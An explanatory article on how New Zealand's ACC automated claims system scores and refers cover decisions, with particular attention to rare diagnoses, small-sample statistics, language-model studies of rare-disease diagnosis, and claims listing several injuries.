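# Excluding atypical cases from automated claims decisions

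## How an automated claims system decides which claims to decide

An automated claims system is software that settles insurance or benefit claims without a member of staff reading them. The organisations that run these systems usually send some claims to staff instead, which is called referral. Many of these claims are unusual, either because few people have claimed for the same diagnosis before or because one form lists several conditions. The system must therefore first check whether each claim is ordinary enough to settle automatically.

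New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), has published its method of sorting claims in some detail. ACC pays for treatment and rehabilitation, and it pays weekly compensation to people whose injuries keep them off work. The Accident Compensation Act 2001 broadly limits it to injuries caused by accidents, so ACC must first decide whether the Act covers the injury in each new claim, which it calls a cover decision. Until September 2018, staff made every cover decision by hand.

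According to ACC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018), 2.1 million claims arrived in the 2016–17 financial year, and about 69 registration staff at two sites processed roughly 8,000 a day. A complete claim for an accident outside work took about 30 seconds. ACC's technical summary of the new system (2018) reports that ACC accepts about 96% of claims, and that around 90% went through without further information or investigation.

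### One sprained ankle

ACC's public page *How we assess claims* gives the example of John, who trips while walking his dog and sprains his ankle. His doctor sends ACC the standard claim form, the ACC45, which contains a diagnosis code, the date and place of the accident, and a line or two of free text about how it happened.

The software first matches the form to John's record and stops the claim if information is missing or the diagnosis is outside the provider's competence, such as an acupuncturist diagnosing a broken bone. Someone then has to sort out the form. A group of models called the Accident Description Service also turns the free text into coded fields, such as the cause of the fall, mainly for injury statistics. ACC stated in 2018 that these fields had no part in cover decisions, but its later documentation lists cover decisions among their uses (ACC, 2022).

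Claim-type rules check for particular injury codes and keywords, and send certain kinds of claim, such as hearing loss, to specialist teams whatever their score. About 95% of new claims, including those for a sprained ankle, trigger none of these rules.

John's claim also gets two scores. The probability-of-acceptance score estimates how likely ACC's staff would have been to accept it. A claim that scores above a threshold qualifies for automatic acceptance. ACC can change this threshold and has done so. The complexity score predicts the claim's cost. If a claim falls just under the threshold but its predicted cost is low, it is still accepted automatically, because investigating it would cost more than it is worth. Expensive claims in that range go to staff, as do all claims well below the threshold, whatever their predicted cost.

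Both scores then pass to a rules engine, a program that applies ACC's written business rules and issues the result. One rule refers the whole claim to staff if any diagnosis on it scores too low. John has a single injury with a high score, so the engine accepts his claim and he gets a text message. In ACC's other example, Jane falls off a cliff while tramping and has a hernia among her injuries. Accidents seldom cause hernias, so her claim goes to a member of staff.

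ACC's documents order these steps differently, but the order hardly affects the outcome. Under the policy ACC (2023) released, the models score every claim, including those that the claim-type rules will hold whatever their score. That way the scores already exist if ACC changes the rules.

### From weights to a probability

The probability of acceptance comes from a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The method gives each feature of a claim a weight, adds the weights up, and converts the total into a probability:

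*s* = constant + weight for diagnosis + weight for delay + weight for provider + …

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a total of 3 gives about 95%, and a total of 6 gives about 99.8%. A large negative total gives a probability of practically zero.

ACC's model uses seven features: the diagnosis, the delay between accident and claim, the person's age, the place of the accident, the provider's past acceptance rate, the time since ACC last declined a claim from the same person, and whether the description contains certain words. The diagnosis counts for much more than the other six together, and age counts for least. ACC left out gender and ethnicity. ACC sets the weight for very rare diagnoses so low that those claims always go to staff.

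Suppose, with invented weights, that the constant and the weight for John's sprained ankle add up to 5.5, the doctor's good record adds 0.5, and prompt filing adds 0.3. The total is 6.3, which gives a probability of 99.8%. If the description also contains a word that often appears in declined claims, with a weight of −3, the total drops to 3.3 and the probability to 96.4%. In ACC's tests, a threshold of 97.73% let through 90% of the eligible diagnoses. The word would put John's claim below that threshold, although staff would very probably accept the claim either way.

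At that threshold the model accepted 115,558 diagnoses in the test data, of which ACC had eventually declined 409, so it was 99.65% accurate. Accepting everything unread would already have been right about 96% of the time, but the model still cut the error rate to about a tenth of that baseline's. ACC attributes most of the 409 errors to information that arrived after registration.

ACC estimated the weights from 12 million anonymised claims lodged between 2010 and 2016. Only 4% of the claims were declined, and a model can look accurate on such data by predicting that every claim will be accepted. ACC therefore raised the share of declined claims in the sample to 15%. It also used the latest decision on each claim instead of the first, so a claim that staff had accepted and later revoked counted as a decline.

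The score therefore predicts ACC's own behaviour, as ACC acknowledged in the privacy assessment. It does not directly measure whether an accident happened or whether the Act applies, and past mistakes by staff affect it. An expert reviewed 329 test claims that staff had declined but the model would have accepted, and thought staff had been right about 119 and wrong about ten. The other 200 did not belong in the test, because business rules would have diverted them before they reached the model.

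### The choice of model

Written rules would have been easier to build, but ACC considers them manageable only with one or two variables, and a cover decision needs more than five. ACC's example of such a rule is to accept a claim if the diagnosis code is S572 and the description does not mention a gradual process.

ACC also considered neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees). It expected these to be slightly more accurate and quicker to adapt, but rejected them because their predictions would be very hard to interpret or check, especially with inputs like diagnosis and provider, which take thousands of values that don't group neatly. The models would also have been harder to move into ACC's other software, whereas a logistic regression needs little more than look-up tables and addition.

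Anyone who asks for their claim file can see the scores and business rules that affected the cover decision, according to ACC's *Explaining your claim information*. Because the score is a sum, ACC can trace which feature lowered it. The model as a whole is harder to monitor. In a 2019 review, ACC noted that it could monitor the final scores but could not easily track the variables underneath them. It also warned that adjusting individual weights by hand, among many thousands, risked unintended consequences.

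### Accept or refer, never decline

The system can either accept a claim or mark it as "held", which is ACC's word for referral. Only a member of staff can decline a claim.

This rules out the error that would hurt claimants most directly, an automatic refusal of cover to someone entitled to it. The system can still accept a claim it should have referred (a false acceptance) or refer a claim it could safely have accepted. Staff can also wrongly decline a referred claim.

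ACC argued in 2018 that neither type of error by the system would do much harm. A needless referral delays the claimant by a day or so, because staff were already meeting a target of deciding each claim, or passing it to a specialist team, within 24 hours. A false acceptance costs ACC money, but not much, because the system uses the complexity score to accept marginal claims only when they are cheap. This last reason seems weaker for an expensive claim that meets the probability threshold without the complexity score.

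False acceptances look rare in practice. Staff were checking about 650 automatically accepted claims a week, and by October 2019 they had found seven false acceptances in 37,000 checks. ACC's *Complete cover decision QA check*, the staff procedure as of 2023, applies these checks to claims just above the threshold, where one would expect the most errors. If the earlier checks worked the same way, the error rate across all automatically accepted claims was probably even lower. But the checkers use the information on the form at registration, so they cannot catch an error that only later medical evidence would reveal. Most of the errors they did find involved an accident too slight to explain the injury, and ACC conceded that the model has no way to detect this.

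In 2019 the system accepted about 90% of the claims outside the specialist types, or some 85% of all claims. But only about 60% of all claims went from the doctor to a cover decision with no human step, because so many forms needed attention first. That share rose to around 65% by late 2020. In *Algorithm automates ACC's claims process*, McBeth (2019) reports that, according to a data scientist at the firm that built the models, people once waited weeks for a letter and could now get a text within seconds. By ACC's own figures, however, the average time to approve a simple claim fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5. The share of claims approved within an hour changed much more, rising from under 20% to 65%.

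In January 2025, ACC still described the same basic accept-or-hold design in a response to an information request (ACC, 2025). It reported receiving around two million claims a year and accepting about 97% of them.

ACC also uses a newer, separate tool called HICO on claims it has already accepted. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) describes the tool, which has been in full use since June 2026. HICO uses a large language model to read the records of people on weekly compensation and flags cases in which staff might suspend payments. It screens minor injuries such as sprains and strains once payments have run for 50 days, and by late November it had flagged more than 2,100 claims. If John's ankle kept him off work that long, HICO could flag a claim that another system had accepted in seconds. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid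 surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports ACC's reply to critics that humans still make all its decisions. That can only refer to suspensions, since a straightforward sprain gets cover without anyone looking at it. The rule against automatic refusal applies to the initial cover decision and doesn't protect claimants from a later suspension.

### Three meanings of "complex"

ACC's public list of "complex" claims includes serious injuries, hearing loss and injuries that could have several causes. These have little in common except that staff handle them, so it helps to distinguish three properties.

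ACC's complexity model measures how costly a claim is. ACC built it from past spending on treatment and entitlements. Its inputs include the diagnosis, the time off work, earlier payments to the same person, and words like "minor" in the description.

Some claims are legally specialised. ACC's *Cover decision timeframes policy* defines a "complicated claim" as one for treatment injury, disease or gradual injury from work, certain mental injuries, or any injury reported more than 12 months late. ACC has two months to decide these claims and 21 days to decide the rest.

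And some are hard to predict, because past claims like them are few or went both ways.

A claim can have any one of these properties without the others. A broken neck from a car crash is very expensive, but it was clearly caused by an accident. Hearing loss from noise at work needs a specialist team, but the software recognises it reliably from a few injury codes. ACC handles a groin hernia under its procedure for "simple" claims, but staff still have to find out how sudden the force was, whether the person stopped what they were doing, and how soon they saw a doctor.

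Atypical cases are claims unlike most of those ACC used to build its models. They are hard to predict, and the complexity score was not designed to identify them. An unusual but inexpensive claim gets a low complexity score. If its probability of acceptance falls just short of the threshold, the system still accepts it because its cost is low.

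## Rare conditions and the shortage of past cases

ACC's probability model includes a rule that catches some unusual claims. If ACC has received too few earlier claims for a diagnosis, a member of staff decides the new claim, however little it is likely to cost.

### What makes a condition rare

For an automated claims system, a rare condition is a diagnosis with too few past claims to support a reliable estimate. Doctors, by contrast, usually call a disease rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. High blood pressure is very common, but accidents don't cause it, so ACC probably receives few claims for it. A specialist hospital may hold hundreds of records of a disease that affects one person in 100,000.

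The way an organisation codes diagnoses also affects which conditions count as rare. ACC accepts codes from three systems, with over 80,000 diagnoses available. Suppose doctors record the same injury under three codes, and ACC has 15 past claims for each. The 45 claims together might support a rough estimate, but if ACC counts each code separately, it will treat the injury as three rare conditions. ACC doesn't explain in its technical summary whether it merges equivalent codes. An appendix to the summary gives the number of diagnoses as only 4,000 to 5,000, possibly because most of the 80,000 codes rarely appear on claims.

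The shortage is most extreme when nobody has claimed for a condition before. A model can make a weak estimate from ten past claims, but with none it has to use a default.

Rare outcomes, such as ACC's declines, are a separate problem from rare diagnoses. Raising the share of declined claims in the modelling data to 15% gave the model more examples of declines in general, but it added no claims for any rare diagnosis and may have removed some. ACC had 12 million past claims but used only two million to build and test the model. If it drew these from the full 12 million, it kept about 62% of the declined claims and 15% of the accepted ones, so a diagnosis with 30 accepted claims would have had four or five left. ACC doesn't say whether it calculated the diagnosis weights from this sample or from the full history.

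### The frequency floor

A frequency floor is the minimum number of past claims a diagnosis needs before the model may decide claims for it. In 2018, ACC gave a weight of −1234.5 to any diagnosis with fewer than 20 accepted claims or fewer than 30 claims in total. Because the model adds its weights together, nothing else on the form can offset this one. If the constant and the other features add up to 6, the total is −1228.5, and the probability of acceptance starts with more than 500 zeros after the decimal point. The exact weight has no special meaning, and ACC also used it for forms that gave a negative age.

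Neither a low predicted cost nor a common injury on the same form can rescue such a claim from referral.

ACC could have written the floor as a separate rule in the rules engine, but it built the floor into the score. Claimants can ask to see their scores, and someone with a very rare injury would presumably find a probability of zero. The zero means ACC had too little data to predict anything, but it looks like a confident prediction that staff will decline the claim, even though staff may have accepted every such claim they ever saw.

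The two parts of the rule exclude different diagnoses. A diagnosis with 25 past claims, all accepted, fails because it has fewer than 30 claims. A diagnosis with 5,000 past claims, 15 of them accepted, also fails, but it isn't rare. ACC has plenty of evidence that staff nearly always decline it. The weakest record that passes is 20 acceptances out of 30 claims.

ACC gives no reason for choosing 20 and 30, and it doesn't report how many claims go to staff because of the floor. The number is probably small, since each diagnosis below the floor has few claims. Even if 5,000 diagnoses had 29 claims each, they would make up only 145,000 of the 12 million claims, or 1.2%.

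### Borrowing from the average

A diagnosis that barely meets the minimum number of past claims still has an unreliable acceptance rate. With 30 past claims, a single decision the other way moves the rate by more than three percentage points. For such diagnoses, ACC therefore started from the overall acceptance rate and adjusted it according to the number of observations. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

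ACC describes its adjustment only in words. A standard formula is:

adjusted rate = (*a* + *m* × *r*) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of past claims for the diagnosis, *a* is the number that staff accepted, and *r* is the overall acceptance rate. The constant *m* controls how strongly the estimate is pulled toward *r*. This has the same effect as adding *m* imaginary claims with average outcomes to the record.

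Suppose the overall rate is 96% and *m* is 50, a value invented for illustration. A diagnosis with 24 acceptances out of 30 has a raw rate of 80%. The formula raises this to (24 + 48) / 80, or 90%, because the 50 imaginary claims outnumber the 30 real ones. A diagnosis with 2,400 acceptances out of 3,000 has the same raw rate, but its adjusted rate is only 80.3% because 50 imaginary claims have little effect on a total of 3,000.

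The formula can also lower a rate. Thirty acceptances out of 30 become 97.5%, slightly below the 97.73% threshold from ACC's tests. If everything else about the claim were average, a diagnosis would need 39 acceptances in a row to pass. Shrinkage would then act as a second, softer floor. With an *m* of 10, however, 30 acceptances would be more than enough. ACC hasn't published its value of *m*, which matters about as much as the official floor of 30.

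The bigger weakness is the assumption that a rare diagnosis resembles an average one. Most of ACC's claims are for ordinary injuries like sprains and cuts, so these largely determine the overall rate. Some diagnoses are probably rare in ACC's records because accidents seldom cause them. For those, 96% is too high a starting point, and the adjustment from 80% to 90% in the example above goes in the wrong direction. Adjusting each diagnosis toward the rate for similar injuries would be better, but that requires grouping the diagnosis codes sensibly, which ACC found difficult.

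### What thirty claims can establish

Suppose ACC has accepted all 30 of its past claims for some diagnosis. The observed decline rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher if those claims happened to be straightforward. If the true decline rate is *d*, the chance of 30 claims without a decline is (1 − *d*)^30, which falls to 5% when *d* is about 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, the 30 acceptances rule out only decline rates above about 9.5%.

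For *n* claims without a decline, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Past claims, none declined | Upper limit on the decline rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 74 | 4.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 855 | 0.35% |

ACC declines about 4% of claims overall, so it takes 74 acceptances in a row to show that a diagnosis is no riskier than the average claim. It takes 299 to show that the decline rate is below 1%. At the threshold above, ACC eventually declined 0.35% of the diagnoses that the model accepted in testing. Showing that one particular diagnosis is that safe would take 855 acceptances in a row.

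These are the best cases, because they have no past declines. A diagnosis with 20 acceptances and 10 declines also meets the minimum number of past claims, and its true decline rate could be almost 50%. The model would still refer most of those claims, because their scores would be too low. The risk comes from diagnoses that look safe by luck. If 1,000 diagnoses each had 30 past claims and a true decline rate of 10%, about 42 of them would have no past declines, and their counts would look the same as those of diagnoses that really are safe.

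The calculation also assumes that the 30 claims are independent and that the decline rate stays the same. If 20 came from one clinic, or if one staff member decided most of them, they provide less evidence than 30 independent claims. ACC's data ran from 2010 to 2016, so a diagnosis with 30 claims had about four a year, and some of the decisions were eight years old when the system started.

A floor of 30 keeps the model from relying on almost no past cases and guarantees that staff have accepted the diagnosis at least 20 times, but it doesn't establish a low error rate. The practical effect depends on how many such diagnoses there are. With four claims a year and a decline rate of 9.5%, a single diagnosis would produce one false acceptance about every two and a half years, which is negligible for an insurer with two million claims a year. A thousand such diagnoses would produce about 400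 a year, though this estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every diagnosis has a decline rate at the upper limit.

If ACC raised the floor to 299, referrals in the earlier example of 5,000 diagnoses just below the floor would rise from 1.2% of all claims to about 12%. A floor of 30 seems a defensible compromise when false acceptances cost little and other checks exist, but it would be much harder to defend in a system that could refuse claims.

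### Failures that an average conceals

ACC's test results can't show how well the model handles rare diagnoses. Suppose 500 of the 115,558 diagnoses that the model accepted at the 97.73% threshold were rare, and 100 of those were among the 409 that ACC later declined. The model would have been wrong about 20% of the rare diagnoses and 0.27% of the rest. Getting all 500 right would have raised its overall accuracy only from 99.65% to 99.73%. Nobody could tell from the overall accuracy that the error rate for rare diagnoses was more than 70 times the rate for the rest.

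The 500 is invented, because ACC breaks its results down by threshold, gender and ethnicity but not by how common the diagnosis is. The test data was too small to test rare diagnoses individually anyway. It was a 10% sample of claims from the last six months of 2016. A diagnosis with 30 claims in seven years would have about two claims in six months, and an average of 0.2 in the sample. Most diagnoses near the floor probably didn't appear in the test. ACC could have grouped them and measured the error rate for the whole group.

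Computer scientists have known about this problem since at least 1989, when Robert Holte, Liane Acker and Bruce Porter described it in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*. They studied programs that learn a set of rules from examples, where each rule covers some of the cases. A "small disjunct" is a rule that correctly classifies only a few of the training examples. They found that many of these rules had high error rates, even when the rule set as a whole did well, and that it was difficult to delete the bad ones without harming other rules. They also tried making the small rules more specific, so that each applied only to cases very similar to its examples. This helped somewhat, but they considered the problem unsolved.

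Unlike those programs, a claims system can leave the small groups to staff, but first it has to identify them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), by Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, examines what happens when the labels in the data don't identify the groups. One example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients in the data already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on X-rays with a drain and 0.77 on those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall score of 0.87 hid the poor performance on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

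The same thing can happen within a diagnosis code. ACC's floor counts claims per code, so a code with 50,000 past claims passes easily. If 40 of those claims involved an unusual cause of injury, the model has few examples of that cause to learn from, but the code's total doesn't show this. The accident description might reveal the unusual cause if it contains one of the model's key words. For example, ACC found in testing that the model accepted claims for injuries caused by bodily functions instead of an outside force, so it added words like "yawn" to the model to help catch them.

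### How current models handle rare diseases

ACC's model learned only from ACC's claims. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text, including medical literature, so it may contain information about conditions that an insurer has never seen. This could make the shortage of past claims less important. Most of the recent evidence comes from tests of diagnosis, in which the model has to name a disease from a description of the patient. Deciding a claim is a different task, because the diagnosis is already on the form. The tests still help show whether newer models do worse on rare conditions, and why.

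In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of system on real patients, using standardised lists of their symptoms. They split the diseases into two groups at a frequency of one person in 100,000 and counted how often each system's first answer was right.

| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open language models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
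| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, a tool clinicians already use | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Symptom-profile matching | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Nearly all the small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, did reasonably well on the less rare diseases but very poorly on the ultra-rare ones. DeepSeek's much larger model lost only about half its accuracy. Its 22.4% accuracy on the ultra-rare cases is slightly overstated, because it returned no usable answer for 90 of the 939, and those 90 were harder than average.

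Other tests have produced much better results. In Chen, Zhou and colleagues' *RareLens* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked the correct rare disease first in 57.1% of cases using information from the first visit, and in 81.0% once it had laboratory and imaging results. A system that combined several models' answers reached 65.5% and 88.4%. Accuracy was much lower in Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues' *MIMIC-RD* (2026), which tested five older open models on the hospital notes of 145 patients. The best of them ranked the rare disease first about 20% of the time and missed about 60% of the diseases even with ten guesses.

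The format of the information accounts for some of this variation. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their own model on records from a Beijing hospital in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. The right disease was among the model's top five answers 67% of the time when it had the full text of the notes, and 35% of the time when it had only a list of standardised symptoms. Jiang and colleagues gave their models only such lists, so those models would probably do better with complete records.

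More information seems to help most with rare diseases. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, gave four models 28 cases of a common lung disease and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare inflammation of cartilage. Accuracy on the lung disease was between 82% and 93% throughout. On the rare disease, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 32% to 71% after it received the examination and test results. The study covered only one disease of each kind, but its results are a concern for automated claims decisions because the ACC45 form has a diagnosis code and a line or two about the accident, which is closer to what the models had at the start.

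Newer generations of language models were 2.3 times as accurate as older ones in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), which used 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* Scores ranged from 16% to 39%. *When AI Gives Dead-End Medical Cases Another Look* (Hembree, 2026) describes a project in which researchers used AI to re-examine 376 cases of rare disease in children that specialists had not solved, and reached 18 confirmed diagnoses. None of the language-model comparisons above includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

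Models may continue to do worse on rare conditions than on common ones even after their overall scores improve. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 50 simulated patients, using a score that combines accuracy with how often the model answered. GPT-5.4 scored 95 out of 100 on common diseases and 75 on rare ones. It had also supplied the symptom probabilities that the researchers used to create the patients. A separate program that calculated with those probabilities scored 83 on common diseases and 84 on rare ones. So GPT-5.4 apparently had the relevant information about the rare diseases but didn't use it consistently.

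One possible reason is a pull toward whatever is common, which is also how shrinkage works. Kesmen and colleagues compared two versions of their own program on another set of 50 patients. One started from the frequency of each disease in the data, and the other from the assumption that all diseases were equally likely. On the rarest third of diseases, the first was right 62% of the time and the second 77%, a difference of only two patients out of 13. The second version also got two more patients wrong among the moderately common diseases, so overall accuracy was exactly 70% for both, and an organisation that looked only at that figure would have thought the choice made no difference.

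### Rare, unseen or just difficult

Tests of diagnosis mostly define rarity by how many people have the disease, but for a claims system the relevant measure is how many examples the model has had. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 15 studies, helps to separate the two. The average accuracy was 43.3%. It was 52.0% on a collection of cases in which 29% of the diseases were ultra-rare, and 21.7% on one in which 53% were. Rarity in the population can't be the whole explanation, because the best models without extra tools scored only 16–20% on a third collection, in which 30% of the diseases were ultra-rare and each case involved a different disease.

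The number of examples had a much clearer effect in one system that the review covers, which its developers had trained further on rare-disease cases. On new patients, it was right 47.6% of the time if the disease had appeared in that training and 7.0% of the time if it hadn't. Another system, which looked up reference material and had no extra training, was right 13.8% of the time on the unseen diseases. The extra training may therefore have lowered accuracy on diseases it didn't cover. Nguyen and colleagues rated every result in their review as being at high risk of bias, mainly because the models' training data might have included the test cases. That would tend to make the scores on published cases too high.

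Artificial examples can make up part of the shortage. The study of Beijing hospital records had real training cases for only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Adding synthetic cases, which language models wrote from published descriptions of symptoms, raised the share of these diseases with training cases to 33%, and accuracy on that group rose by 7.3 percentage points. An insurer could try the same with rare claims, but somebody would have to decide whether the Act covers each invented claim, whereas a textbook can supply the correct diagnosis for an invented patient. If ACC's experts are willing to make those decisions, they might as well write them down as rules.

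Detecting that something is wrong can also be easier than identifying it, and detection is enough to refer a case. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies*, summarises a study of models that look for abnormal tissue in biopsies from the digestive tract. The best model detected, with high accuracy, cancers it had not been trained on, though it missed some subtle changes.

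A rare claim can be very easy to decide. Suppose ACC has received 12 claims for the traumatic amputation of both thumbs and accepted all of them. By the formula above, the true decline rate could still be as high as 22%. Nobody who reads the diagnosis would believe that, because "traumatic" means that an injury caused the amputation, but the formula is based only on the number of claims. ACC's floor therefore sends the claim to staff, who presumably accept it in under a minute. Some organisations instead use medical knowledge to speed up such claims, as the US Social Security Administration does for the severe and often rare conditions on its Compassionate Allowances list.

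The symptom-profile tool in Jiang and colleagues' comparison suggests that the same is true in diagnosis. It compares each patient with a written description of every disease, so it needs one good description instead of many past cases. Its accuracy fell only from 31.4% to 25.6% on the ultra-rare diseases, while the small language models lost nearly all of theirs, so those diseases can't all have been intrinsically hard to recognise. This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because some of the descriptions came from the same publications as the patients. Jiang and colleagues removed the most direct overlaps, but a stricter correction lowered the tool's accuracy on the ultra-rare diseases from 25.6% to 5.2%.

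Common conditions can be difficult too. ACC has presumably handled thousands of claims for groin hernias, but staff still have to look into how each one happened. Hernias are common enough to meet any plausible frequency floor, so if ACC raised its floor from 30 to 299, staff would see more double amputation claims but probably no additional hernia claims.

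## Several conditions in one claim

ACC applies its frequency floor to each diagnosis separately, based on the number of past claims for that diagnosis. A multi-condition claim, which lists two or more diagnoses or disabilities, can meet the floor for each one even if nobody at ACC has seen that combination before.

Claims for several conditions are common. By January 2025, ACC had accepted about 9.8 million of the claims lodged between 2020 and 2024, and 29% of the accepted claims listed more than one injury code. Most of these had only two injuries, but ACC sets no limit on the number, and 2,206 claims had eleven or more approved injuries.

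### More combinations than claims

A list of *n* diagnosis codes contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs. ACC's 80,000 codes make about 3.2 billion pairs, or roughly 270 for each of the 12 million past claims used to build its models. ACC's appendix gives a lower figure of 4,000 to 5,000 diagnoses, which still makes 8 million to 12.5 million pairs.

That lower count is close to the number of past claims, but most claims list only one injury and so contain no pairs. Two injuries make one pair, three make three, and ten make 45. The accepted claims from 2020 to 2024 contain about 6.2 million pairs of approved injuries, which is less than one for each possible pair. Even if all pairs came up equally often, ACC would need more than 190 years to collect 30 examples of each. ACC could not collect enough examples of every combination of three, since 5,000 diagnoses make almost 21 billion of them.

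Two common diagnoses can easily be rare in combination. Suppose each appears on one claim in 1,000, which gives each 12,000 past claims, or 400 times the floor. If the two injuries are unrelated, they appear together on one claim in a million, so ACC has only 12 examples of the pair.

Injuries cluster because a single accident tends to hurt neighbouring parts of the body. There are probably thousands of past claims for a sprained neck with a sprained back, while most possible pairs of injuries have never occurred. Some codes cover several injuries, such as multiple broken ribs, so those combinations have their own claims history.

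ACC could also apply its floor to pairs, but it would then refer a great many harmless claims. A cut finger and a bruised knee may be an unusual pair, but no one needs to review that claim. An unusual combination matters only if it changes the right decision, and ACC can't tell whether it does from the number of past claims.

### One low score refers the whole claim

The ACC45 form has room for ten diagnoses, and the model gives each one its own probability of acceptance. If any probability falls below the threshold, the rules engine refers the whole claim to staff. ACC's example is a form that lists alcohol poisoning and a sprained ankle. The model would most likely accept the sprain but not the alcohol poisoning, so both go to staff.

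The model's other features describe the whole claim, so the scores on one form should differ only because of the diagnosis weights, and the diagnosis with the lowest weight determines the outcome. The system therefore handles a claim for alcohol poisoning and a sprained ankle as it would a claim for alcohol poisoning alone.

This works well when one diagnosis is doubtful and the rest are fine. An average would work much worse, because nine diagnoses at 99.9% and one at 80% average 97.9%, which would pass the 97.73% threshold from ACC's tests.

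The drawback is that claims with more injuries are more likely to go to staff. At that threshold, 90% of eligible diagnoses passed. If each diagnosis had an independent 90% chance, a claim with three would pass 73% of the time and a claim with ten only 35%. The real figures are probably higher, because diagnoses on the same form share the claim's other features and tend to pass or fail together. Still, someone with a sprained ankle may have to wait because of another diagnosis on the form.

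The rule also covers only the diagnoses on the form at registration. In 2018 the engine ran once per claim, so it didn't score injuries that a doctor added later. ACC said these additions were one reason some claims that the model would have accepted were declined. Under the procedure that ACC released in 2025, staff still decided whether to cover each added injury. Claims with eleven or more approved injuries presumably reached that number through later additions, since the form holds only ten.

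### When a combination changes the answer

Two diagnoses that each look safe can be doubtful together. For example, a claim might list a strained right wrist and a strained left wrist, with no fall in the description. Either strain alone would be an ordinary accident claim, but the two together might suggest an injury from months of repetitive work, which ACC sends to a specialist team as a gradual-process claim.

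Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one feature depends on whether another is present. A model can represent it with an extra term. Let *A* be 1 if the form lists the right wrist and 0 if it doesn't, and let *B* do the same for the left. With invented weights, a model without an interaction might be:

*s* = 6 − 0.5*A* − 0.5*B*

The version with an interaction has one more weight, which counts only when *A* and *B* are both 1:

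*s* = 6 − 0.5*A* − 0.5*B* − 3.5*AB*

| Injuries on the form | Probability without the interaction | Probability with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Right wrist only | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Left wrist only | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Both wrists | 99.3% | 81.8% |

At a threshold of 97.73%, only the model with the interaction refers the claim for both wrists. ACC's method is even simpler than the model without the interaction. It scores each wrist separately, gets 99.6% for each, and accepts the claim.

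A second condition can also make a claim less doubtful. In ACC's example of Jane, the hernia is suspicious by itself. If she also broke her pelvis when she fell off the cliff, there would be little doubt that the fall involved a sudden, violent force. A staff member can take this into account, but the model scores the hernia as if it were her only injury.

ACC couldn't simply add an interaction for every pair of diagnoses. A model with 5,000 diagnoses needs 5,000 weights for them, but it would need another 12.5 million for the pairs, which is more than the number of past claims. ACC could more realistically include only the pairs that are common or that experts consider suspicious. It could also group the diagnoses into 20 body regions, which make only 190 pairs, though a grouping that works for wrists may not work for hernias.

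Medical research gives some idea of how much less accurate a model is when it leaves out interactions. *Co-Occurring Diseases and Mortality in Patients With Chronic Heart Disease* (Holm, Frølich and colleagues, 2025) followed all 766,596 adults in Denmark diagnosed with heart disease between 1995 and 2015, and recorded when each patient developed any of 14 other chronic diseases. It compared two models of the death rate, one that combined the diseases' separate effects and one that also allowed interactions. The simpler model underestimated the effect of some combinations by a factor of up to 1.4. Some interactions involved five factors.

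Even with 14 diseases, the researchers couldn't start from a model with every possible interaction, because the computation was too large. They added interactions step by step and kept those that improved the fit. An insurer with thousands of diagnoses would have to be far more selective.

How much an extra diagnosis matters also depends on what the patient already has. In *Multimorbidity trajectories and their sex-specific impacts on risk of mortality and re-hospitalisation*, Ennis, McClean and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital records from the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people. Among men with one group of heart diseases, each earlier diagnosis multiplied the death rate over the next year by 1.57. Among men whose cancer had spread or had no clear origin, it multiplied the rate by only 1.12, probably because the cancer accounted for so much of the risk.

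These studies predict death, but ACC's model predicts cover, and that difference favours ACC's method. ACC decides cover for each injury, so it can accept the sprained ankle and decline the alcohol poisoning on the same claim. Of the 2.87 million accepted claims that listed several injuries, about 119,000 had at most one approved injury after ACC excluded duplicates and injuries it had declined or was still assessing. For most claims, whether an accident caused one injury probably doesn't depend much on the other injuries listed, so separate scores seem reasonable. The risk is mainly in combinations of injuries that suggest a different cause.

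Finding those combinations after the system has started is difficult too. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes a method that searches for groups of patients for whom a medical risk model performs unusually well or badly. Most of the groups it found combined three or more characteristics, such as age, sex and blood pressure. ACC checks its automatic acceptance rate by gender and ethnicity separately, which could easily miss a problem confined to a group such as older women with two particular injuries.

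### How small errors accumulate

A claim with several conditions also gives the system more chances to be wrong, even if the conditions don't interact. If a system makes five independent judgements and each is 98% reliable, the chance that all five are right is 0.98^5, or about 90%. With ten judgements it is about 82%. To get all five judgements right 98% of the time, the system would have to be about 99.6% reliable on each.

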